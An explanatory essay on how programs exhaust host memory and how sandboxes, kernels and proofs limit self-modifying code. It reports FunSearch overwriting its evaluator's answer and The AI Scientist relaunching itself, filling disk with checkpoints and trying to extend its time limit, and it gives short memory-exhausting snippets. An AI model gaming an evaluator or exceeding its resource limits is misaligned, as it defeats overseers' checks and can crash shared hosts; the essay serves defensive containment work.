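# Memory exhaustion as a containment failure, and how virtual machines limit programs that rewrite themselves

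## What does it mean for a program to exhaust its host, and why call it a containment failure?

A program exhausts its host when it takes up so much memory that the machine running it can no longer do its other work. The *host* is the physical computer, operating system, or language runtime that executes other programs, called its *guests*, and must keep running whatever they do. A guest that exhausts its host usually does nothing forbidden. It keeps requesting memory, and the host grants each request. No access check fails, but the host can slow to a standstill or crash, stopping every other guest's work too.

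Any faulty program can exhaust its host, but the risk is greatest where the host runs code that nobody has read. Evolutionary searches and AI models produce *candidate programs*, which people run to see what they do. People often run thousands of them, and sooner or later one grows without limit.

### Where a program's memory comes from

Physical memory is a fixed stock of chips, and a program never deals with it directly. The operating system gives each running program, or *process*, an *address space*: a private range of numbered locations. It also keeps a table that translates those numbers into places in physical memory. The translation works in blocks called *pages*, 4,096 bytes each on most personal computers. Addresses are cheap. On ordinary 64-bit Linux a process has 128 tebibytes of them, about two thousand times the physical memory of a server with 64 gibibytes. So a program can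 run through all the pages in the machine without coming anywhere near the end of its own address space. (Many systems also promise more memory than they have, a practice known as overcommit, and kill a process when the promises come due.)

A program stores data whose size is not known in advance in a region of its address space called the *heap*. Reserving part of the heap is called *allocation*. When the program requests some number of bytes, an allocator looks for a free stretch and, if there is none, gets more pages from the operating system. In C, the programmer must write code to free memory, while in Java, Python or JavaScript the runtime frees it by *garbage collection*, which finds objects the program can no longer reach and reuses their space. Garbage collection does not protect a host from exhaustion, because it cannot free objects that are still reachable, such as the elements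 of a list that a program keeps appending to.

The term *virtual machine* (VM) has two senses. A system VM emulates a whole computer and runs a complete operating system inside it. A language VM, such as the one that runs Java, executes the bytecode or source of a programming language. Both stand between the software they run and the hardware, so both are natural places to limit that software's memory use.

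A *self-modifying program* changes its own code, or writes new code and runs it. Programmers once did this by hand to save space. Today, examples include a Python script that builds a function from text and an AI agent that edits its own experiment and restarts it. The memory use of such a program is harder to control because the host can inspect only the first version before the program starts.

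### Three promises, and the one that memory breaks

A *sandbox* is an environment that restricts what a program inside it, called the guest, can reach and use. Its builder promises what security engineers call confidentiality (the guest cannot read what it should not), integrity (it cannot alter what it should not) and availability (it cannot stop others from working).

A breach of integrity is easy to recognise once it is found. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems behaving in ways their developers had not expected. One concerns FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator scores them. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, recalled that the search found the memory address where the evaluator stored the correct answer and changed the value to one that was easier to reach. That write was wrong in itself, and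 running the evaluator in a separate process prevents it, since one process cannot ordinarily write into another's address space.

Exhaustion offers no single wrong act to catch. Every allocation is of the same kind that every program makes, and the harm lies in the total. Suppose a host has M bytes of physical memory and needs h₀ for itself, while its n guests hold h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ. The host is safe as long as

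h₀ + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≤ M

at every moment. None of the terms is illegal taken alone, and whether one guest's next request does damage depends on what all the others hold. An access rule cannot express this. It answers whether a given program may touch a given object, and the answer is the same the first time and the millionth. Protecting availability takes a running count for each guest and a ceiling on that count. If the ceilings and the host's own share add up to no more than M, the inequality holds whatever the guests do.

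The early theory of virtual machines grouped a program exhausting its host with a program escaping, rather than treating the first as a reliability problem and only the second as a containment failure.

### Memory in the definition of a virtual machine

Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set out the standard conditions in 1974, in *Formal Requirements for Virtualizable Third Generation Architectures*. They described a virtual machine as an efficient, isolated duplicate of a real one, and they placed three requirements on the control program that provides it, which engineers now call a hypervisor:

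- Equivalence: a program behaves under the hypervisor as it would on the bare machine, apart from differences in timing and in the amount of resources available.
- Efficiency: the processor executes the great majority of the guest's instructions directly, without the hypervisor stepping in.
- Resource control: the guest cannot reach any resource that the hypervisor has not allotted to it, and the hypervisor can, under some circumstances, take back what it has allotted.

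Memory heads the list of resources they had in mind. They left control of processor time optional.

In Popek and Goldberg's formal model, the machine has q words of memory and a register that holds two numbers, a starting point l and a size b. When a guest uses address a, the hardware checks that a is smaller than b and that a + l is smaller than q. If so, it uses physical location a + l. Otherwise it *traps*, meaning it stops the guest and transfers control to the hypervisor. The guest therefore has at most b words and could get more only by changing the register. They class any instruction that does this as *sensitive*. Their main theorem states that a hypervisor is possible on such a machine if every sensitive instruction also traps when a guest executes it. A guest's attempt to enlarge its own memory then always goes to the hypervisor's allocator, which can deny the request.

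By this standard, a control program that lets a guest take the host's last page of memory fails to meet part of its definition. Capping a guest's memory doesn't violate the equivalence condition, because the definition allows differences that come from having fewer resources. But this argument doesn't cover many of today's sandboxes, which are not virtual machines in the 1974 sense. A language VM that interprets every instruction fails the efficiency condition, and a container, which isolates a group of processes under a shared operating system, does not duplicate a machine. The reasoning behind the resource condition still applies to them, because a guest that can set its own share of memory can also set everyone else's.

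### The AI Scientist, 2024

The AI Scientist is a system for automating machine-learning research. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. In its first version, a language model proposed an idea and edited a starter script, experiment.py, to test it. A separate program, the harness, ran the script and returned the results to the model, which wrote them up as a paper. The settings allowed up to five experiments per idea and 7,200 seconds for each. According to Dharna and colleagues, the system produced hundreds of papers in a week.

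Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, acknowledged that the code had "minimal direct sandboxing" and described the consequences. In one run, the model added a system call to the experiment script that launched the script again, and the number of Python processes grew uncontrollably until someone intervened manually. The published edit used Python's os.system, which makes the calling process wait until the command it started finishes. Each copy therefore waits for the next, none of them ends, and each keeps its own interpreter, libraries and data in memory.

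In another run the model changed the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network being trained, at every update step. The checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte. In some runs that hit the time limit, the model tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

These reports describe multiplying processes and a filling disk, and neither identifies memory as the resource that ran short. But the failures have the same form as memory exhaustion, because the script was allowed to perform each launch and each save, and nothing counted them.

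Dharna and colleagues, a group that includes two of the AI Scientist's developers, later gave a more favorable account of the system. They describe a "controlled sandbox" with a two-hour budget and say the self-launching script ended by crashing. The crash and the manual intervention may both have happened. The 2024 paper deserves more trust about the sandbox because it was written at the time and its admission reflected poorly on its writers.

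### Was there anything to break out of?

*Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, presented the incidents as a small case of instrumental convergence. This is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek resources and remove constraints, because both help with almost any goal. Several readers disagreed. One compared the model to a junior engineer who misunderstands what a test is for and raises a timeout to make it pass.

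The most detailed reply came from a commenter called nostalgebraist, who had read through the released code. The harness and experiment.py are separate files, and the model's job was to edit only experiment.py. The time limit shown in Sakana's screenshot seems to have been in experiment.py, so changing it altered the experiment but not the harness. The released prompts contained no rule against changing the limit.

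The prompt may explain the relaunch. It included the statement that "we will run the command" after each change, and a line in capitals requiring the change to use that command format. A model could easily take this as an order to include the command. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompt, and its wording matches what the commenter gave. The model's note on its edit also fits this explanation, since it described the purpose as starting the next experiment automatically once the current one had finished. On this reading, the terabyte of checkpoints was simply waste. The commenter wrote that "there was no sandbox," and as far as anyone knew there was no rule either. He also granted that the screenshots match nothing in the released logs and appear to show an earlier version of the code, so part of this account is reconstruction.

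The objection about motive looks right to methodical readers of the code, and nobody in the thread produced evidence against it. It would be wrong to say that the model escaped, but the processes multiplied and a person had to stop them. Containment depends on whether the host can keep working whatever a guest does, so a confused guest can cause a containment failure as well as a hostile one. The 2024 case was more a lack of containment than the defeat of a mechanism. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an agent that edits its own supporting code, likewise requires that containment not "rely on the model's cooperation".

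In 2024 the developers recommended strict sandboxing, which meant running the system in a container, blocking internet access except to the literature database it searches, and limiting storage. The storage limit addresses the terabyte of checkpoints. None of these measures clearly addresses the relaunch, because a container doesn't cap memory or the number of processes unless its operator sets those limits. Yamada and colleagues describe a later version that runs each experiment as a separate process for at most an hour and restricts its interaction with the operating system to files in its own working directory. That restriction keeps the checkpoints in one folder but doesn't limit their total size. Other developers have since set memory limits; *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), for example, gives each experiment's container 8 gigabytes.

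One argument for giving such systems few restrictions is that they can fix mistakes their designers missed. Lu and colleagues forgot to create an output folder in one of their templates, and the system corrected the error in every successful run. A memory limit would not have prevented this repair, because it restricts how much memory a program uses, not which actions it can attempt.

### What changes when nobody is watching

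The AI Scientist's developers told Dharna and colleagues that attempts like these are "easy to spot and patch" at current levels of ability. This assumes that somebody is looking, but many systems now run on the assumption that nobody is. For example, the instructions to the agents in *Scientist World* (2026) include the lines "You are fully autonomous. There is no human in the loop."

Without an operator, a program whose memory use grows slowly is as dangerous as one whose memory use grows fast. A program that gains 100 mebibytes a minute is only a nuisance to someone at a keyboard, who can kill it. Left alone, it fills 64 gibibytes in just under eleven hours. A long search is also likely to run into rare faults. If one candidate program in ten thousand would exhaust the host, and the faults are independent, a search that runs ten thousand candidates has a 63 per cent chance of hitting at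 least one. At fifty thousand candidates, the chance is above 99 per cent.

The loss is also larger, because a crash of the host ends every program on it. If an evolutionary search keeps its population in memory, one member that crashes the host destroys the whole population and all progress since the last save to disk. *AgentBay* (2025) describes the same hazard for agents that learn by playing games, where thousands of trials can cause crashes and memory leaks that destabilise the host. It gives each agent a separate sandbox with enforced quotas. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which reports on agents that run studies with human participants, cites minimal human oversight as a reason for hard limits on run time and storage. The host has to stop a runaway program itself, as a person at the keyboard used to do, before the program brings down the others.

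## How does a small program fill the memory of a whole machine?

How a program grows determines how long the host has to react. Some two-line programs take days to fill a machine's memory, and others take seconds.

### Patterns of growth

The slowest pattern is a leak, in which a program keeps a little more data on every pass through a loop and never releases any. A log held in memory and a cache with no size limit can both grow this way. A 2014 talk by the Go team about its online playground, which runs code that visitors type into a web page, included a program that leaks deliberately by adding a 100,000-byte node to a linked list on every pass of an endless loop. After about 687,000 passes, it has requested 64 gibibytes (GiB). Every node stays reachable, so garbage collection frees nothing. Because the growth is linear, anyone who plots memory use against time can see in advance that memory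 will run out.

Doubling gives much less warning. If a loop repeatedly joins a 1 KiB (1,024-byte) string to itself, the string is 2ⁿ KiB long after n steps, so it reaches 1 GiB in 20 steps and 64 GiB in 26. One step before the string fills the machine's memory, it takes up only half of it. The runtime normally builds the new string while the old one still exists, so the step that produces 64 GiB needs 96 GiB. If the processor can fill 4 GiB of new memory a second, which is an ordinary rate, the first 20 steps take half a second altogether. A monitor that samples once a second can record a string of 1 KiB at one reading and 2 GiB at the next.

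Integers can grow the same way. Python stores whole numbers of any size and uses more memory as they get longer. Squaring a number roughly doubles its length, so 33 squarings starting from 2 give a number that takes up slightly more than 1 GiB. The 15-character expression `1 << 8589934592` produces the same number with a single shift.

Unbounded recursion usually harms only the program itself. Each unfinished function call occupies a frame on the stack, a separate region of memory that Linux commonly caps at 8 mebibytes, so the process crashes long before it can exhaust the host's memory. Some languages allow a much larger stack. Go's runtime, for example, enlarges the stack as needed and by default stops runaway recursion only at about a gigabyte.

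A program can also grow by copying itself. A fork bomb, named after the Unix call that duplicates a process, only copies itself. If every copy forks once per round, 15 rounds produce 32,768 processes, the traditional Linux limit for a whole machine. Parent and child share their pages until one of them writes, so a bare fork bomb uses up process slots and processor time before memory. Copies that each load their own data, like the relaunched scripts of the AI Scientist, do use up memory. In 1969, a program called RABBITS reportedly copied itself in a similar way on a Burroughs 5500 at the University of Washington.

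### The list that extends itself

The best documented small case comes from Python. In March 2012 a user, aaron315 (2012), in *enumerate() lead to system crashes*, reported that extending a five-element list with its own numbered elements took the computer down. Four hours later Lehtinen (2012), in *list.extend() called on an iterator of the list itself*, got the same effect without the numbering, which placed the problem in the extend operation. The shortest version is two lines:

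```
L = [None]
L.extend(iter(L))
```

An iterator over a list keeps a position and returns the element there until the position reaches the end of the list. Here, Python appends each element it reads to the same list, so the end moves one place further each time the iterator advances and the loop never finishes. Each new entry is an 8-byte reference to the same object, so 16 GiB holds about 2.1 billion of them. At 50 million appends a second, filling that memory takes about 43 seconds.

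The two lines became better known in 2016 through *Challenge*, a thread on Python-Dev, the mailing list of Python's developers. Jon Ribbens had written a sandbox that analysed untrusted code before running it and rejected any use of a name starting with an underscore, because earlier escapes had relied on such names. He invited readers to break it. Serhiy Storchaka replied with code that nested a million iterators inside one another, and the resulting recursion crashed the interpreter. Benjamin (2016) then posted the self-extending list and commented that on his Linux machine it "doesn't just crash Python." Goble (2016) typed it into Python 3.5 on Windows. The whole system froze, and he had to hold the power button down for five seconds.

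Both men seem to have run the lines in ordinary Python, and Benjamin said he hadn't looked at the sandbox. Still, the lines contain no underscore, and a rule about names doesn't limit the length of a list. Broytman (2016) repeated the experiment with the process's address space capped at about 100 megabytes, and Python stopped almost at once with an ordinary MemoryError.

Python's developers could fix some related failures. Rigo (2004), in *A cute new way to get an infinite loop*, traced the immediate crash of a similar one-line program to a defect in the extend operation, which left the list half-built while other code could still read it. Self-extension is harder to call a defect. In a later discussion, pyos (2012) argued that it behaves just like a loop that appends to the list it is reading, and that the Python tutorial tells programmers to copy the list first. That seems right, which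 means fixing the interpreter won't protect the host, because a correct interpreter will still run a program that allocates memory without limit.

### What Linux does when nobody has set a limit

Natali (2012), replying to the original bug report, thought the machine had run out of memory and was "thrashing to death." He added that the kernel should eventually kill the process, "well, in theory." The delay comes from how Linux allocates memory.

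When a program requests memory, the kernel usually grants the request without setting any memory aside. This is called overcommit, and it works because most programs reserve more than they use. The Linux kernel documentation's *Overcommit Accounting* describes three settings. The default refuses only obvious excess, which in recent kernels means a single request larger than all physical memory and swap (disk space that holds pages evicted from memory) combined. Another setting grants every request. The strict setting caps the total granted to all programs at swap plus a share of physical memory, normally half, so a program generally gets an error when it requests too much memory instead of being killed when it writes to that memory.

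The request therefore succeeds under the default. The kernel supplies a physical page only when the program first writes to that part of the memory, and until then every read returns zeroes from one shared page. This means a shortage shows up during an ordinary write to memory, which gives the program no error code to check.

As free pages run low, the kernel takes back pages that other programs are using. The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* gives two thresholds. Below the low one, a background task named kswapd discards pages whose contents also exist on disk and writes others out to swap. Below the minimum, a program that requests memory has to wait while the kernel frees some. This applies to every program on the host, including those that have barely grown. If programs are still using the evicted pages, they need them back almost at once, and loading them pushes out other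 pages. The machine then spends its time moving pages and does very little other work, which is what Natali meant by thrashing.

Natali suggested turning swap off or switching to strict overcommit to see what changed. Without swap, the kernel runs out of memory sooner, but it can still thrash because it can discard the code of running programs and then have to read it back from disk. A machine can also freeze without overcommit. Windows commits no more memory than physical memory and the page file can hold, yet Goble's Windows machine froze.

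The kernel calls the OOM (out-of-memory) killer, which ends one process so the rest can keep running, only when it can't reclaim enough pages to continue.

### How the kernel picks a victim

The OOM killer ranks processes by a score. The Linux kernel source adds up a process's resident memory (the part in physical memory), its swapped-out pages and its page tables, and takes the sum as a proportion of what is available. When the whole machine has run out, the calculation is

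score = 1000 × (resident + swapped + page tables) / (physical memory + swap) + adjustment

When memory runs out, the kernel kills the process with the highest score. An administrator or a program can adjust each process's score with a number from −1000 to +1000. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_oom_score_adj(5)*, +500 is roughly equivalent to letting every other process use 50 per cent more memory, and −1000 exempts the process from being killed.

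This rule replaced a more complicated one. An earlier version of the source, Linux kernel's *oom kill*, listed several aims, including losing as little work as possible and sparing anything "innocent of eating tons of memory." That version counted all the address space a process had mapped, used or not, and on desktop machines it sometimes killed the KDE or GNOME desktop instead of the program responsible. The developers gave this as a reason for the rewrite in Linux kernel's *oom*, which counts only memory in use. Today's score is easier to predict, but it doesn't account for how much work would be lost by killing a process.

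Choosing which process to kill by size works poorly when the largest is the supervisor, which launches the candidates and collects their results. Older kernels gave it some protection by killing the children of a chosen process first, which spared servers and system daemons where possible. Hocko (2020), in *doc, mm*, noted that the kernel no longer had this rule or the 3 per cent discount for processes with administrator rights, which some manuals still mention.

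The adjustment can also make the killer choose the wrong process. In a kernel test posted in December 2025 on Patchew, a site that tracks proposed patches, a script on a 128 GB machine started thirty copies of a command that reads an endless stream of zeroes into memory. The killer first ended the manager of the user's session and its helper. Neither had any resident memory, but each had an adjustment of +100, which counts as a tenth of the machine's memory. When ten or more copies are running, each holds less than that on average. Chron (2019), in *mm/oom*, gives a clearer example, in which a critical device manager had an adjustment of +1000 when it should have had −1000.

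Setting the supervisor's adjustment to −1000 exempts it from being killed, but new processes inherit the value. If the supervisor starts its candidates without resetting it, they are exempt too, and the kernel has to kill something else. Resetting it is easy because a process needs privilege only to lower its own value, not to raise it.

Operators can switch the ranking off. Arch Linux's *proc sys vm.5* describes a setting that makes the kernel kill whichever process made the request that couldn't be met. This avoids a search through the process list, but the killed process might be a supervisor that was adding a line to its log. Another setting overrides the first and makes the whole machine panic, which means it halts or reboots.

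### Twenty candidates and a supervisor

Suppose a host has 16 GiB of memory and 4 GiB of swap. The kernel and system services need 1 GiB and the supervisor holds 3 GiB. Twenty candidate programs hold 256 MiB each, or 5 GiB together, so 7 GiB of memory are free. Nobody has set any limits or adjustments. One candidate starts doubling a 1 KiB string, again at 4 GiB a second.

After one second the string has reached 2 GiB and the host has 11 GiB in use. After two seconds the string is 4 GiB and the host has 13 GiB in use. If a monitor takes its readings at those moments, just after each copy finishes, an alarm set at 90 per cent does not go off. The program then requests 8 GiB for its 23rd step, and the kernel grants the request because it is less than the host's 20 GiB of memory and swap combined. The old and new strings together need 12 GiB, but the host has only 7 GiB of memory and 4 GiB of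 swap to hold them. Physical memory is full after another three-quarters of a second. From then on the program can grow only as fast as the disk allows, and the supervisor may stall while the kernel moves its pages to swap and back. When swap is full as well, the doubling program holds 11.25 of the 20 GiB and scores about 562, while the supervisor scores 150 and each of the other candidates about 12, so the kernel's out-of-memory killer correctly picks the doubling program.

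If the supervisor holds 9 GiB because it keeps the whole population and its history in memory, the host runs out one step earlier, when the doubling program holds 5.25 GiB. The kernel kills the supervisor because its out-of-memory score is 450, higher than the doubling program's 262, and the search is lost. If the candidates go on running without the supervisor, the doubling program uses the freed memory for two more steps and dies while trying to fill a 16 GiB string.

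In a third case, the supervisor is again at 3 GiB, but the runaway candidate launches copies of itself, each with its own data, instead of doubling a string. If 11.25 GiB is split evenly among a hundred processes, each scores about 6.

| What uses up the memory | Supervisor's score | Runaway's score | Killed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One string doubling, supervisor at 3 GiB | 150 | 562 | The runaway |
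| One string doubling, supervisor at 9 GiB | 450 | 262 | The supervisor |
| A hundred copies, supervisor at 3 GiB | 150 | 6 each | The supervisor |

In the case with the copies, the kernel kills the innocent candidates next, because at about 12 points they also outrank every copy. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_oom_score(5)* (2025) records that kernels before version 2.6.36 raised the score of a process that had created many children. That would have raised the score of a fork bomb, but also that of any supervisor with twenty candidates.

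### Out of memory at the Go playground

These patterns also occur outside planned experiments, in public services that run strangers' programs. The Go playground compiles whatever a visitor submits, runs it in a sandbox and sends back the output. In *x/playground*, an entry in Go's bug tracker, a developer looking through the service's logs reported "lots of crashes" from lack of memory.

He filed the report before investigating, so it gives only a tentative guess at the cause. He doubted that the new sandbox, built on Google's gVisor, was responsible, because it was switched off at the time. He suspected the Recorder, the part of the service that stores a program's output so that the page can play it back with the original timing. If he was right, the host used up the memory storing what its guests had printed. A program that prints in an endless loop needs almost no memory itself, but a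 service that keeps every line until the program ends can run out of memory.

Compiling also uses the host's memory. On a Go forum, a user named Dawid reported that Conway's Game of Life, one of the Go website's own sample programs, failed with an out-of-memory error on two computers. The work happens on the server, so his computers were not the cause, and the error came from the Go compiler before the game had started. He thought a smaller board would fix the problem, but the board's size seems unlikely to affect the compiler. If the change helped, it may have been only because the program was compiled again. A memory limit on the submitted program alone would not have covered the compiler or the Recorder.

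## Can a host tell beforehand how much memory a program will need?

No method can determine, for every program, whether its memory use will ever stop growing. A host can in principle compute whether a program will exceed a particular limit, such as 4 GiB, but doing so takes far longer than anyone could wait. Practical predictions exist for programs in restricted languages, but they stop holding when a program changes its own code. A host that knew each program's needs in advance could refuse the dangerous ones before they started, whereas the kernel's OOM killer acts only once memory has run out and can kill the wrong process.

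### Does the program's memory use have any limit?

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, whose memory is an endless tape of cells. *A Note on Accelerated Turing Machines* defines the space a computation uses as the number of cells it touches, which may be infinite. Once a cell has been touched, it continues to count. Memory use is bounded if the number of cells is finite.

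A program with bounded memory may never finish, since an empty endless loop needs only a few memory cells. Still, a short construction connects the question of whether a program's memory use is bounded to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case. In the usual proof, one assumes that such an algorithm exists and then writes a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

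Now suppose someone had a procedure that could tell, for any program, whether its memory use is bounded. Take any program P with input x, and wrap it in a new program Q:

```
log = []
while P has not finished on x:
    carry out one more step of P
    append an entry to log
```

If P halts after a million steps, Q uses memory for a million log entries plus whatever P used, which is a finite amount. If P never halts, the log grows forever. So Q's memory is bounded exactly when P halts, and applying the procedure to Q would determine whether P halts. No procedure can do that for every P, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

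No algorithm can compute, for every program, even a loose upper bound on the memory it will use if it halts. Proving this for machines with two registers, each holding a whole number of any size, is an exercise in the University of Cambridge's *Computation Theory* (2000) exam. Suppose an algorithm could compute an upper bound B on the numbers in the registers during any run that halts. A configuration of the machine consists of the current instruction and the two numbers, so a program of L instructions has at most L × (B + 1)² configurations in which neither number exceeds B. If the program is still running after that many steps, either a register has exceeded B or the machine has repeated a configuration and is looping. In both cases the program will never halt, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

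Both results apply to methods that must work for all programs. They don't rule out a method that finds bounds for many programs and gives up on the rest.

### Will it go over a given limit?

A real host has a fixed amount of memory, and this makes the question decidable. A deterministic program that reads no input and is limited to k bits of state has 2ᵏ possible states. The state is everything that determines the next step: the data, the registers, the position in the code and the code itself. Within 2ᵏ steps the program must halt, request more than k bits, or return to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat the same cycle forever and never exceed the limit. The host can detect this just by counting steps, because a program that is still running within the limit after 2ᵏ steps must have repeated a state.

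According to the University of Washington's *Lecture 8*, a Turing machine with q control states and g symbols, confined to n cells, has at most n × q × gⁿ configurations. For 10 control states, 2 symbols and 20 cells, that is about 210 million, which a processor doing a billion steps a second would get through in a fifth of a second. For 100 cells, the processor would need about 40 quadrillion years.

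One kilobyte of state is 8,192 bits, so the procedure may have to run for 2⁸¹⁹² steps, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. For example, a program that keeps its code in 24 bytes and uses the other 1,000 as a counter goes through 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ values before it returns to the first, without ever requesting more memory.

Anyone who reads the counter program can see that it stays within its kilobyte, but there is probably no fast way to check this for programs in general. *Reachability in Fixed VASS* (2023) restates the textbook result that deciding whether a machine accepts its input within n cells is PSPACE-complete. This means that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory translates efficiently into this one. A fast method for this problem would therefore give fast methods for all the others, including many that have resisted decades of effort, though nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

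In *On Undecidability Results of Real Programming Languages*, Kirner, Zimmermann and Richter argue that halting is decidable for C and Java programs, even if recursion can go arbitrarily deep, because variables and pointers hold a finite range of values and the heap is therefore finite. (Some languages are exceptions. If procedures can take other procedures as parameters and contain local ones, a program can simulate a Turing machine on its call stack, even when every variable holds only true or false.) They therefore object to the common practice of justifying approximate program analysis by saying that the halting problem is undecidable. They don't claim that exact analysis is feasible. In their model of C, a heap with 16-bit addresses and 16-bit values already has 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible contents. Their correction seems right, but it doesn't help a host in practice, because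 exact analysis would take too long on a real machine.

State counting works for one input at a time, but a host may want an assurance that covers every input. The University of Illinois' *“Homework” 11* (2018) covers both cases. An algorithm can decide whether a machine accepts a particular string of length n within n² cells, but no algorithm can decide whether the machine accepts at least one string within that limit. The limit grows with the input, so if the machine can use padding at the end of its input as blank tape, any computation that finishes will fit once there is enough padding. The question is then again as hard as the halting problem.

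### Deriving a bound from the program's text

*Static analysis* examines a program without running it. In 2003 Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost published a type system that derives bounds on the heap space of functional programs, in which functions build new data instead of changing old data. A type normally records what kind of value a variable holds, but in this system it also records how many credits each part of a data structure carries. The program must use up one credit for every memory cell it allocates. If the input always carries enough credits for these allocations, the total number of credits is an upper bound on the memory the program allocates.

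*Automatic Linear Resource Bound Analysis for Rust via Prophecy Potentials* (Lian and Wang, 2025) explains the method with a small function that walks along a list and uses up abstract units of a resource. The version below uses the same number of units, but each unit is a heap cell. It builds a new list in which every element appears twice.

```
twice(list):
    if list is empty:
        allocate 1 cell       (end marker)
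    else:
        allocate 2 cells      (two copies of the first element)
        twice(rest of list)
```

Let each element of the input carry a credits, and let the function start with d credits of its own. The analysis reads one condition off each branch:

- For an empty list, the function has d credits and spends 1, so d ≥ 1.
- Otherwise it has d credits plus the a credits on the first element. It spends 2 and must pass d on to the next call, so d + a ≥ 2 + d, which means a ≥ 2.

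The smallest solution is a = 2 and d = 1, so the program allocates at most 2n + 1 cells for a list of n elements. The conditions are linear inequalities, and standard software solves thousands of them quickly. If the input has a million elements, the host can calculate before the program starts that it will allocate at most 2,000,001 cells, or about 32 megabytes at 16 bytes per cell.

The original method found only linear bounds. *Efficient Cost Bounds with Linear Maps* (2025) describes later versions that derive polynomial, exponential and logarithmic bounds on time or energy as well as memory. Resource Aware ML builds the analysis into a version of the functional language ML, and *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (2026) covers programs that can break off partway through a computation.

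The restrictions on the language remain severe. Lian and Wang's prototype for Rust, a systems programming language, handles borrowed references and recursion but not unsafe code, closures, generic types or nonlinear bounds. Garbage collection is another difficulty. Niu and Hoffmann, in *Automatic Space Bound Analysis for Functional Programs with Garbage Collection*, point out that most techniques either assume the programmer manages memory by hand or ignore freed memory. If a loop creates a million temporary objects, an analysis that ignores freed memory will count them all, even if only one exists at a time. The bound is safe, but a host that relied on it would reject a harmless program. None of these systems analyses ordinary Python, the language of the AI Scientist's experiments.

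### Code that arrives with a proof

A host may have neither the source code nor the time to analyse it. *Proof-carrying code* leaves that work to the supplier, who sends a proof with the program. The host checks the proof before running the program. David Aspinall, who worked on the idea at Edinburgh, notes that the supplier may need arbitrarily complex methods to construct the proof, but that checking it is always a simple computation.

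Early systems of this kind verified that a program would not corrupt memory, but Weirich observed in *Paper Announcement* that they usually left out limits on resources. Crary and Weirich (2000) addressed this with a type system that certifies resource bounds, which may depend on a function's arguments, and a compiler that produces certified programs automatically. Their main example was running time.

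The three-year, EU-funded Mobile Resource Guarantees project applied the idea to heap memory. *Mobile Resource Guarantees*, by Sannella, Hofmann and colleagues, describes a working prototype. A programmer writes in Camelot, a small functional language. The compiler derives a heap bound by Hofmann and Jost's method, then outputs Java bytecode and a proof script. The receiving machine checks the script with the proof assistant Isabelle and executes the bytecode only if the proof holds for that exact program. The proofs were about 22 to 32 per cent of the size of the code. The recipient must install and trust Isabelle, which the researchers thought acceptable for fairly powerful machines.

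Their simplest analysis accepts a program only if no recursive function allocates memory. That guarantees a constant bound, but it rejects `twice`, which Hofmann and Jost's method handles easily. Sannella and colleagues accept that some programs will get no certificate even though they would have stayed within the limit. Any sound method must reject some such programs, because the general question is undecidable.

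The project's main logic describes only runs that finish, so a program that allocates forever trivially satisfies every bound stated in it. The researchers built a separate logic for proving that a program finishes.

A proven memory bound usually depends on the size of the input, while a device's limit is a fixed number. *Mobile Resource Guarantees and Policies*, by Aspinall and MacKenzie, distinguishes a "guaranteed policy", which comes with a proof, from a "target policy", which describes the device. A phone with 10,000 free cells could accept `twice` for lists of up to 4,999 elements, because the program would need at most 9,999 cells.

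### What happens when the program rewrites itself

The state-counting argument still holds for programs that rewrite themselves. The k bits include the code, so a program that rewrites one of its instructions only moves to another of the same 2ᵏ states. Code that it downloads counts as input. Self-modification doesn't make the undecidability result any worse either, because a program with fixed code can simulate a self-modifying one by treating the changing code as data.

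A proof about a program's memory use doesn't carry over when the program rewrites itself. Suppose `twice` changes its last line to call itself on the whole list instead of the rest. On any nonempty list, it now allocates two cells per call and never reaches the end. The certificate for 2n + 1 cells remains valid only for the old code. A fresh analysis would catch the change. The new call needs the credits on the first element again after the function has used them, so the condition becomes d + a ≥ 2 + d + a. This reduces to 0 ≥ 2, which has no solution.

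So the host must have a new proof for every rewrite, or refuse to run the new version. In the Mobile Resource Guarantees design, the compiler produces the proof using information from the source language that bytecode lacks, so a program that writes bytecode directly would need to include a certifying compiler. Refusing every version without a proof blocks good changes as well as bad ones. Even a small edit, such as the AI Scientist's repair of a template with a missing output folder, would have needed a new proof.

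Making a program's code read-only doesn't stop it from running new code, because the program can contain an interpreter that reads new code as data and leaves the certified code unchanged. A proof about the interpreter would have to bound the memory of every program it might run, and the Cambridge exercise rules out any formula for this in a general-purpose language. The interpreter can have a provable bound if it counts the memory cells it allocates and stops at a limit, but the bound then comes from the limit rather than from an analysis of the programs it runs.

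A host can enforce a memory limit without predicting how much a program will need. At each allocation, it adds the size of the request to what the program already holds and compares the sum with the quota. The check is the same whether the request comes from the original code or from a version the program has just written. This is why a cap on the address space stopped Python's self-extending list almost at once, though nobody had analysed the program.

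A quota exposes a memory shortage only while the program is running. A program that needs 5 GiB under a 4 GiB quota may run for six hours before the host refuses a request, whereas a proof could have shown the problem at the start. Somebody also has to choose the quota, and past usage is a fair guide for repeated jobs but a poor one for AI agents. Aspinall, Maier and Stark combine the two approaches by checking resource use at run time and removing the accounting code from programs they can prove safe. If a program rewrites itself, the accounting code has to stay, because the proof no longer applies after the first rewrite.

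## How do operating systems and hypervisors cap memory?

When a program reaches its quota, an operating system or hypervisor may refuse the next request, slow the program down or kill it. The mechanisms differ mainly in what they count, and this determines which programs get past them.

### Limits on a single process

On Unix systems, a launcher can use the setrlimit system call to set limits on a process before the program starts. One of these limits, RLIMIT_AS, caps the size of the address space in bytes. According to the Linux manual page *getrlimit(2)*, calls that would enlarge the address space beyond the limit fail with the error code ENOMEM.

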